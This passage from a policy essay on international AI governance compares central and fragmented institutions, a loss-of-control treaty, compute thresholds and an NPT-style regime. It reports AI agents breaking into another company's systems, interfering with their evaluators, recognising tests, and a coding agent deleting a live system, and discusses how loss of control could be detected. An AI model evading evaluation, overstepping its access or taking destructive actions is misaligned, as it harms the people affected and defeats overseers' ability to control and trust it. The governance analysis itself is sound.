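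A central body should also be more efficient. Separate institutions each need a secretariat and their own machine learning experts, who are scarce, and governments have to pay for travel and reporting for each one. Poorer states and civil society groups suffer most from this. This is a serious concern for AI because, according to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Small states that are new to the subject would struggle to follow six sets of talks.

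But central institutions are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Talks also tend to get longer as more states join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect particular difficulty where a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments, both of which are true of AI. Guterres's deadline of one year is very ambitious by these standards.

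Central institutions can also be brittle. They may struggle to adapt when the problem changes, as the International Labour Organization did when it tried to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. A company that wants to influence the rules has only one body to lobby, although a regime complex has a similar weakness, since powerful companies and states can send people to every forum and smaller ones cannot. If a flagship AI institution failed publicly, governments might also lose interest in better proposals. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends more on an institution's design than on centralisation.

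A central AI body would also face a trade-off between the number of members and the strictness of its rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew anyway, leaving the other members with the weaker text. An AI body that admitted every state would probably have weak rules on frontier models, but the leading AI powers might stay out of one that began with strict rules.

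Centralisation could also reduce forum shopping, in which a state takes its case to whichever body suits it. Rich countries, for example, resisted efforts to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference. They moved the issue to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. The United States has led most successful cases of forum shopping. But the practice can also help. When talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments left the usual UN forum and negotiated a ban, the Ottawa Treaty.

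A central AI body would leave states with fewer forums to choose from, but they could still refuse to join. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that the problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would only add complexity. They do not recommend one central body for everything. They think a well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one that became hard to change could be worse. For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps.

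Whether one central body would do better probably depends on the task. Scientific assessment gains little from central authority, and having two assessments lets governments compare them. A single set of rules would help most with limits on frontier models, because if several bodies set different limits, developers and states could choose the weakest. The breadth–depth trade-off is also hardest to avoid there, since the limits would achieve little without the United States and China.

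### Could governments strengthen and link what they have?

Supporters of a looser system reply that weak bodies can grow stronger and coordinate without a central authority. Today's centralised trade regime, for example, began with a limited agreement on tariffs and many regional and sectoral deals, which eventually came together in the WTO. Cihon and colleagues accept the example but point out that the process took decades, with long periods of inaction.

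In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos note that states now often prefer extending existing norms and institutions to creating new ones. Some proposals for AI follow this pattern, such as a coordinating committee within the G20 or a new mandate for a technical standards body. The nuclear order also grew in stages, through several linked treaties. The IAEA was founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation only after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers in 1997. Critics cited in the review doubt that AI governance will have that much time to develop.

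Countries can sometimes strengthen an international agreement quickly. The Montreal Protocol followed the vague Vienna Convention within two years. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, much as a few now develop the leading AI models. But the chemical companies had prospects of finding substitutes, while AI developers have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

For AI, governments could start by linking the bodies they already have, without creating a new one. The institute network could supply the test methods for the framework that Guterres wants, and national regulators could require developers to pass the tests. The UN panel could explain the results to countries without their own experts. The network also has an advantage over the Paris Call because the United States was a founding member. China was not, so Chinese models would still fall outside the arrangement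 unless the network admitted China or China agreed to use the same tests.

### Which functions can share a body?

*International AI Institutions* divides the work more finely than Klein and Patrick, who list four functions. Its seven models are scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement of restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. The review also suggests four hybrid institutions that could each combine several of these models.

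A scientific consortium could assess the evidence, run joint research and share the results. A consensus-building forum could bring scientists and diplomats together and perhaps coordinate emergency responses. An integrated regulator could set common rules and check that states follow them. Combining these two jobs makes sense because vague rules are hard to verify. The most powerful combination, a central control body, would restrict the spread of dangerous AI, decide who gets access and monitor compliance.

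Other functions conflict with each other. Wide access to advanced AI makes it harder to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Ho and others, whose proposals the review covers, recognise that an international body for sharing frontier AI could accidentally spread such capabilities. Access and control are easier to combine if states must accept checks in return for access. The IAEA works partly on this principle, since it both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology.

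An international research laboratory would need access to the most advanced models to do useful safety work, but each additional partner would make leaks more likely. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models. Scientific assessment is also hard to combine with enforcement. If a panel's findings automatically triggered restrictions, governments and companies would have a strong reason to fight over who sat on the panel and how it worded its findings. Separate bodies would not remove that pressure, but they would make it easier for scientists to report unwelcome findings.

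Political consensus needs many participants, but strict rules are easier to agree on in a small group. Technical standards may be an exception. The review cites research finding that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, even though their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards.

### Which functions are filled today?

The functions with the most activity are the ones that cost governments least.

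| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report | An assessment of military AI |
| Political consensus | The Global Dialogue, the G7 code of conduct, and the Paris and Bridgetown Calls | Limits that both the United States and China accept |
| Coordination of policy | The institute network and the Council of Europe convention | Common safety standards for frontier models |
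| Enforcement | National and EU law | An international body with power to inspect or restrict |
| Emergency response | A promise in the Paris Call to share alerts | A common alarm and a body to coordinate the response |
| Joint research | Joint tests by national institutes | A shared laboratory for frontier safety research |
| Benefits and access | Proposals for a UN fund and regional chip pools | Assured access to computing power |

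Enforcement is the largest gap, because no international body can inspect a frontier developer or stop a dangerous training run. Filling this gap would require a treaty, or at least an agreement among the countries where the developers work.

Emergency response may be easier to build, because a duty to report an accident does not require anyone to slow down. *International AI Institutions* points to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as a possible model. It requires a state to promptly tell others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and states adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage, and almost five months later governments have no comparable duty to report an AI incident to one another.

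## What would a treaty limited to loss of control contain?

A treaty on loss of control would add to a duty to report accidents other duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as testing models during development and stopping work on dangerous ones. A reporting duty alone would not prohibit developers from causing accidents. The treaty would be thin in that it covers only one class of danger.

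### Three meanings of "thin"

A treaty can also be thin because it requires little of its members or because few states join. Scope, obligations and membership vary independently. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a single class of weapon, but nearly every country belongs to it and its obligations are heavy. Members had to destroy their stockpiles, and inspectors can make a challenge visit when one member suspects another of cheating, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The Council of Europe's AI convention covers a much wider subject but has no inspectors.

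In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that only humans, not AI, would have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. This understanding is limited. It covers one danger and two countries, and neither side has to prove to the other that it is complying.

A treaty on loss of control could also begin with those two countries. The campaign group PauseAI would start with them and add the European Union next. Developers might then move restricted work to a country outside the treaty, so a few members would probably not be enough for long. Even with few members, the treaty could impose heavy duties, because the danger arises inside companies' laboratories and someone would have to inspect them.

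### What earlier proposals agree on

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals since 2023 for international agreements on AI safety. Most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is relatively easy to measure because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. The threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look. Many proposals then require tests of the model and protection against theft, with the caveat that the threshold will need regular revision.

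Proposals differ on where to set the compute threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and others 10^24, and PauseAI 10^25. The highest of these is 10,000 times the lowest. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. Bilge adds a third, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above which nobody could develop them.

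Another dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must, though they concede that full proof is not yet possible. Luca Righetti, a researcher who studies tests for dangerous capabilities, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. When the evidence is inconclusive, a project would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the second.

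The proposals also differ in legal form, though most would use a treaty. Klein and Patrick are among those who expect faster progress from voluntary agreements. Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves many details to later protocols. This would reduce fragmentation, but a convention covering safety, research and the sharing of benefits would no longer be limited to loss of control.

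### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

After the review, Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty. Under this conditional treaty, developers could continue their work unless the risk became unacceptable. The United States and China would have to be parties.

National AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. They could add other measures, since compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. A developer above the threshold would face three kinds of audit.

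The first is an audit of the model. Institutes or other public bodies would test the model several times during development, with access to its inner workings. They could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.

An information security audit would check whether outsiders could steal the model or its code. A thief could remove the safety restrictions and run the model beyond anyone's supervision.

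The governance audit would examine how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear facilities, where its teams read documents and interview employees. Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits, which need less access to secrets. Such audits might have found weaknesses at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

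If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments must make sure that its development stops. The risk can come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, so this treaty is not limited to loss of control. It would ideally cover military models too. Unlike several earlier proposals, it does not exempt an international laboratory.

The proposal does not specify what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They are supposed to be convinced that it does not, but governments must pause the work only if the institutes determine that it does. Uncertain cases could be common, since Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating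 them.

It is also unclear how much power the network would have. The most sensitive tests require security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and the others would then have to accept its results. The American and Chinese institutes would each judge their own country's models, and both would have reasons to go easy on a leading national company. If foreign institutes could overrule the home institute, the network would be close to a supranational body, which neither government is likely to welcome. The proposal sets no voting rule and leaves enforcement to each state.

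### Lighter designs

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposes that states agree in advance on warning signs and on what developers must do when they appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, unusual jumps in computing power, and practices that make it much harder for people to see what an AI system is doing.

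If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause particular steps before reaching it. They would not be under a permanent speed limit. Somebody would still have to watch for the signs, most of which appear inside companies, even though this arrangement looks lighter than a treaty with standing audits. Wagman suggests that independent evaluators stationed inside companies, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could do part of this work.

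The Strategic Foresight Group recommends common safety standards, tests before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). Governments could adopt these fairly easily, since some jurisdictions already have similar reporting rules. But tests before deployment come too late if a system causes trouble while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did.

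Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that permit verification, reporting and independent audits. Rules about process are much easier to check than promises about what a future model will be able to do, because an auditor can see whether a company kept its records or followed a procedure.

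The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society, instead asks governments to agree on outright prohibitions. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including both co-chairs of the UN panel. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but two of its examples deal directly with loss of control. One would ban AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The other would ban systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them.

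These lines are short and easy to explain, but they need more work before they could go into a treaty. For instance, a company might authorise a long programme of self-improvement with a single signature without technically crossing the first line. The campaign recognises that prohibitions are not enough, and also wants auditable verification and an independent body to oversee the treaty. Its deadline for an agreement is the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left, governments have not reached one.

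| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Wagman's proposal | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use | Loss of control and catastrophic biological or cyber harm | For negotiators to decide; examples range from self-replication to child safety |
| What triggers action | A finding of unacceptable risk | Agreed warning signs | A breach of a prohibition |
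| What must happen | Governments stop the model's development | Developers slow or pause specified steps | Governments enforce the ban through national law |

None of the three is limited to loss of control, so a treaty with only that purpose would be narrower than any of them.

### The smallest set of duties

A treaty could drop many of these provisions and still do its job. It would not need a joint laboratory, for example, or a full audit of each company's safety culture. The following duties are probably the minimum. Each state would have to:

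1. make developers declare models that meet the treaty's criteria, including models they use only internally;
2. have someone independent of the developer test those models for agreed warning signs, during development as well as before release;
3. make developers contain the models they are testing and keep a working way to shut them down;
4. stop specified kinds of work when a warning sign appears, until the developer meets agreed conditions;
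5. tell the other parties about serious incidents within a fixed time;
6. accept some means by which the other parties can check all this.

The fourth duty makes the largest difference, because without it states would learn about dangerous models but remain free to do nothing, as they are with a shared assessment. The duty to accept checks is also hard to remove, because each government would otherwise suspect that it was the only one stopping. The other duties could be modest at first. The declaration might be a short form, and the early tests might cover only a few signs.

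The Paris Call already contains voluntary versions of several of these duties. A treaty would make them binding and add the duty to stop.

### Why might rivals accept it?

The United States and China are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or the military uses of AI. Wagman argues that a treaty limited to loss of control doesn't require them to, because neither government would benefit from an AI system that evades human control. Such a treaty would let each keep its own political system and its own view of what AI is for. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) go further and consider mutual restraint the rational choice for both countries.

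*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes rules in several jurisdictions converging on tests for a few extreme dangers. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including events involving loss of control, and China's frameworks require rapid reports of serious incidents. Two governments that already require such reports from their own companies are closer to exchanging them.

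Supporters also point to the Cold War. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that states concluded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention despite deep mutual distrust. But the biological convention gives little reason to rely on trust, since it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

A treaty could also burden countries unequally, even if they face the same danger. The country with the most advanced AI would normally reach the warning signs first and have to stop, while its rival could keep working until it reached the same point. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. To Beijing, however, a pause could look like a way to keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an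 AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Countries would therefore contest the choice of warning signs for national advantage as well as on scientific grounds.

Brookings, another American think tank, recommends that the two countries start with the easier step of regularly exchanging information about AI risks, and discuss red lines only after they have rebuilt some trust. This order makes sense if there is plenty of time, but if the danger is close, it delays the red lines, which are the only part of the agreement that would stop anything.

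### Can states define loss of control before it happens?

The treaty's trigger has to be something that testers can observe before humans lose control. A definition based on the outcome is easy to write, but it would be useless as a trigger, because the government would be ordering people to stop something they could no longer stop.

One candidate is a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Testers can look for this in a laboratory, but the results are uncertain. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can greatly change how well a model does. The UN panel also found that models can recognise some tests.

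Another difficulty, according to Righetti, is that although a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, one that can is not necessarily dangerous in the real world. A government facing an expensive pause would be quick to point this out. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would convince almost anyone. For biological weapons, this might in theory be a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make one. It is hard to see an equivalent for loss of control, because nobody should run the most convincing experiment, which would give an AI system a real chance to escape.

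The treaty could instead set its trigger well before the point of danger. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that indicate a model may be close to crossing a red line. Wagman's warning signs have the same purpose, but they have to be defined in numbers, because officials in two countries could argue for months about whether growth was "rapid".

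Another problem is that some of the signs may already have appeared. Wagman mentions that AI is speeding up AI development and that OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If states wrote her list into a treaty today, they would have to pause some work immediately or set the trigger above the current level. Governments would be tempted to set it just above that level and raise it when their developers came close.

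Control can also be lost gradually. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about how outsiders could detect a loss of control. The paper distinguishes an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an organisation deployed legitimately but that goes beyond what its operators intended. The second case can happen without any new capability, because people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful and end up handing over decisions they never meant to give away.

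Bollinger and colleagues give the example of an incident at Amazon's cloud computing business in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They think the agent was working as designed. A treaty that counted this as loss of control would halt development over ordinary accidents, but one that ignored all such cases could miss people gradually giving up oversight.

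A vague definition of loss of control is good enough for incident reports, because an unnecessary report does little harm, but a pause needs a much more precise trigger. States could draw up a list of specific events, such as an agent copying itself without permission or disabling its monitoring, and combine it with rules for developers, such as keeping complete records of their agents' actions. The list would sometimes stop harmless work and would miss dangers that nobody had thought of, but it would still be more workable than asking diplomats to judge in each case whether control had been lost.

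An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies publish hazard levels for AI, like those for nuclear facilities, within six months. The levels would cover loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Six months seems optimistic, but negotiators could use the levels as a first draft.

### Does a compute threshold keep its meaning?

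A fixed compute threshold covers less over time, because developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train when the treaty begins could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the original model but not its equivalent three years later. To keep covering equally capable models, the negotiators would have to divide the threshold by three every year, which would bring it to 1/243 of its original level after five years.

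Lowering the threshold would bring more and more companies and universities under the treaty, including many whose work was harmless, and each would need checking. The necessary computing power might eventually become too common to monitor.

Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Governments cannot renegotiate and ratify a treaty that often, so a technical body would need the authority to change the number. Even a narrow treaty would then require a good deal of what Abbott and colleagues call delegation.

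Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of danger. Bollinger and colleagues report that capability increasingly depends on inference compute, the computation used to run a model. After training, a developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer. It can also run many copies of the model, and a threshold on training compute does not account for how many.

The alternatives to a compute threshold are harder to measure. Experts have no standard way to score the quality of training data, for example, and capabilities are difficult to predict before training. The threshold is probably most useful for deciding which models to test first, which is how most proposals already use it. A model that shows one of the agreed warning signs should come under the treaty no matter how little compute its developer used.

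### What would the treaty leave out?

Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, is the easiest omission to defend. Stopping it requires rules about who gets access to a model and what they do with it, while a loss-of-control treaty mainly aims to keep the developer's own systems contained. Leaving misuse out would also shorten the negotiations. But institutes would already be testing the models for loss of control, and checking whether they help with biological weapons would take little extra work. Rival governments also share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists. A treaty that began with loss of control could therefore reasonably add the use of AI to develop biological weapons.

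Omitting military AI is much more damaging. A system that people cannot stop is just as dangerous when an army owns it, and a government could escape the treaty by moving a project to its defence ministry. Scholefield and colleagues are right to want military models included, but including them would be very hard. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds no clear case in which major powers agreed to hold back work on an important weapon when nothing else could take its place.

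Negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1963, so they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. The nuclear powers then tested underground for decades. An AI treaty could similarly limit large commercial training projects, whose data centres are visible, but leave out secret military work. A better compromise might be to apply the rules on containment and shutdown to military AI and negotiate separately over which weapons are acceptable.

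The treaty would also do nothing about the concentration of power. It might even worsen it, since an AI system that reliably obeys its owners is more useful to a government that wants to dominate its citizens or its neighbours. Negotiators would probably still have to leave this issue out, because a treaty on surveillance or political freedom would bring back the disagreements that the narrow scope was meant to avoid. But the omission makes the treaty a rather poor offer for the many countries without leading developers, which would get some protection from a disaster in someone else's laboratory but no access to the technology and no say in how its owners use it.

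## What would a non-proliferation treaty for AI look like?

A non-proliferation treaty for AI would offer countries without leading developers access to the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for restraint. The model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Some parts of the nuclear bargain apply to AI much better than others.

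### Five states and everyone else

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They must not give their weapons to others or help other states make them. Every other party promises not to make or acquire any.

The cut-off date was easy to apply because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. It also permanently closed the group of recognized nuclear-weapon states to new members. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it has never joined.

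In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager sketch an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, called NPT+. A small club of major powers would keep advanced AI and stop it from spreading further. The members would agree on norms for using it and compensate countries that went without it. The United States and China would be the obvious members.

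AI has no equivalent of a test explosion to show which states qualify. Negotiators could admit every state whose developers had trained a model above some compute threshold by a set date, but other governments would hurry to qualify before it. The threshold would also soon be out of date. A bomb from 1967 can still destroy a city, while AI developers surpass their best models within months. Negotiators would have to decide whether other countries may build what the admitted states had a few years earlier. Allowing it would only delay the spread of each capability, while forbidding it would widen the gap between the two groups every year.

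### Peaceful technology in return

The NPT recognises every party's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and parties that can help others with it should do so. The IAEA provides much of this help, for example by training technicians and supplying equipment for cancer treatment. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban offers similar help with peaceful chemistry. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), who compared international agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses in *Governing dual-use technologies*, suggest that AI agreements could also attract members by offering help with peaceful uses.

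For AI, the simplest form of access is an internet service, which lets people use a model without it leaving the supplier's computers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a broader offer, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly keep essential inputs from non-member states.

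Most nuclear power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a country can generate electricity without holding the material for a bomb. Peaceful and military uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model, because the skill that lets it repair software also lets it find flaws to attack. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager regard it as an open question whether countries could benefit from advanced AI without having the technology itself or its riskiest inputs. They think a treaty restricting chips would be difficult or impossible to set up if the chips that national economies depend on were also good enough for advanced AI.

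Access over the internet avoids that problem but makes the user dependent on the supplier, which could withdraw the service during a dispute. A government that ran its hospitals on foreign models would then have few alternatives. Countries would probably want firmer guarantees than the NPT gives, perhaps including models they could run on their own computers. The club would hand over only models it considered safe to share, which would probably not be the best ones.

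### The promise to disarm

Article VI of the NPT commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline. Many states without nuclear weapons regard this commitment as what they were promised in return for not acquiring them. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes has disarmed.

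The parties review the treaty every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. According to the United Nations, the last draft omitted the first draft's language on the urgency of disarmament, its criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

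Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure to reach consensus to a single regional issue, Iran, and sees the same pattern in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association (2026), in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, also points to Iran, but blames the five nuclear-armed states for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament. The two accounts are compatible, since the text that the Iran dispute blocked contained little to constrain the five. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the five were wrong to assume that other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

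The AI proposals have no close equivalent of this promise. Norms of use would limit what the club's members did with advanced AI, but not how much of it they had. Members would also lose more by giving it up, because AI models earn money and speed up research every day, whereas a government can dismantle warheads without making its citizens poorer. A promise to give up the lead later would be even harder to believe than Article VI, and countries outside the club know how slowly the five nuclear-weapon states have acted on that promise.

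### Safeguards and significant quantities

A party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. It declares what it has, and its plant operators keep accounts of the material. IAEA inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The treaty does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states, although each lets the agency inspect some civilian facilities.

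Nuclear inspectors aim to find out in time if a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which it might be able to make a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

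The IAEA's time limits for detecting a diversion depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. With fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, this could take only weeks, so the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. Low-enriched uranium must be enriched further first, so the agency allows about a year.

For AI, the items to count would be specialised chips. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. A treaty could define that number of chips as a significant quantity. But a developer willing to spend a year on the run would need only about 8,000 chips, and a training method three times as efficient would cut the number for the 90-day run to under 11,000.

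The IAEA has not had a comparable problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using broad capability tests to adjust compute thresholds. Regulators could lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

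### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material, mainly to check that it was still in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium, including an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the 1940s. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings at a site the agency had been visiting for years.

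In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplement to states' safeguards agreements. States that accept it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide nuclear work can decline it. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

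An AI treaty would need something similar from the start, since a government could keep an orderly register of its declared chips and train a forbidden model on undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to be able to visit undeclared data centres and ask about chip purchases and electricity use. They could not rely on swabs, which pick up the particles uranium leaves behind, because a computer that ran a forbidden training project last month may look just like one that did not. Hatz also cites Girish Sastry and others, who say that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

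### The treaty's record

In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Today nine do, four more than the original five. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the treaty, although Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built a few bombs in secret, dismantled them and then joined in 1991.

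This is a better result than Kennedy expected, but the treaty is only part of the reason. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argue that it worked because the major powers made non-proliferation central to their foreign policy, giving security guarantees to states that complied and threatening states that did not. They also mention international norms, since few countries have built nuclear weapons even though doing so has become easier.

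Security guarantees would be a weaker incentive to forgo AI than to forgo nuclear weapons. A country under American protection has less need for its own bomb, but a promise to defend Japan would not make Japanese companies more productive. The club would have to replace the technology's economic value as well as its military value, and the economic value could be much larger.

Iran's case also suggests how much a non-proliferation regime depends on its most powerful members. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work, according to Wasil and colleagues. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and sanctions and long negotiations followed. In 2015, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still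 reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. A country considering a similar bargain for AI would want to know what would happen to its access if a leading power's government changed.

### Why the regime is not supranational

The IAEA inspects countries under agreements they have signed. It has 178 members, and a 35-seat board makes its main decisions, with 13 seats going to countries with advanced nuclear technology. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the board can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, but the agency cannot punish anyone.

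The Security Council has some supranational power because it can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. But each of its five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, can veto sanctions against itself or a friendly state. If an AI treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, the United States and China could do the same, since both are permanent members.

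In 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a much stronger body, an international authority that would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and do all the dangerous work itself. The committee had concluded that inspections could not make states secure as long as rival governments ran their own nuclear programmes, and it expected endless disputes over which activities were peaceful. Under its plan, inspectors would have a simpler job, because any national plant of the forbidden kind would be a violation, whatever its intended use.

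Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, and without Soviet support the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

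Hatz reports two explanations of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and others emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The order of the steps supports this explanation. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, and even afterwards only the Americans would have known how to build them. Other countries would probably reject, for the same reason, an AI plan that let one country keep its best models until all the others had submitted to control.

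### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most detailed AI version of the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to comply.

The agency would both promote AI and check on it, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology, and it would monitor companies and large data centres directly. Trager and others instead propose certifying whole countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety.

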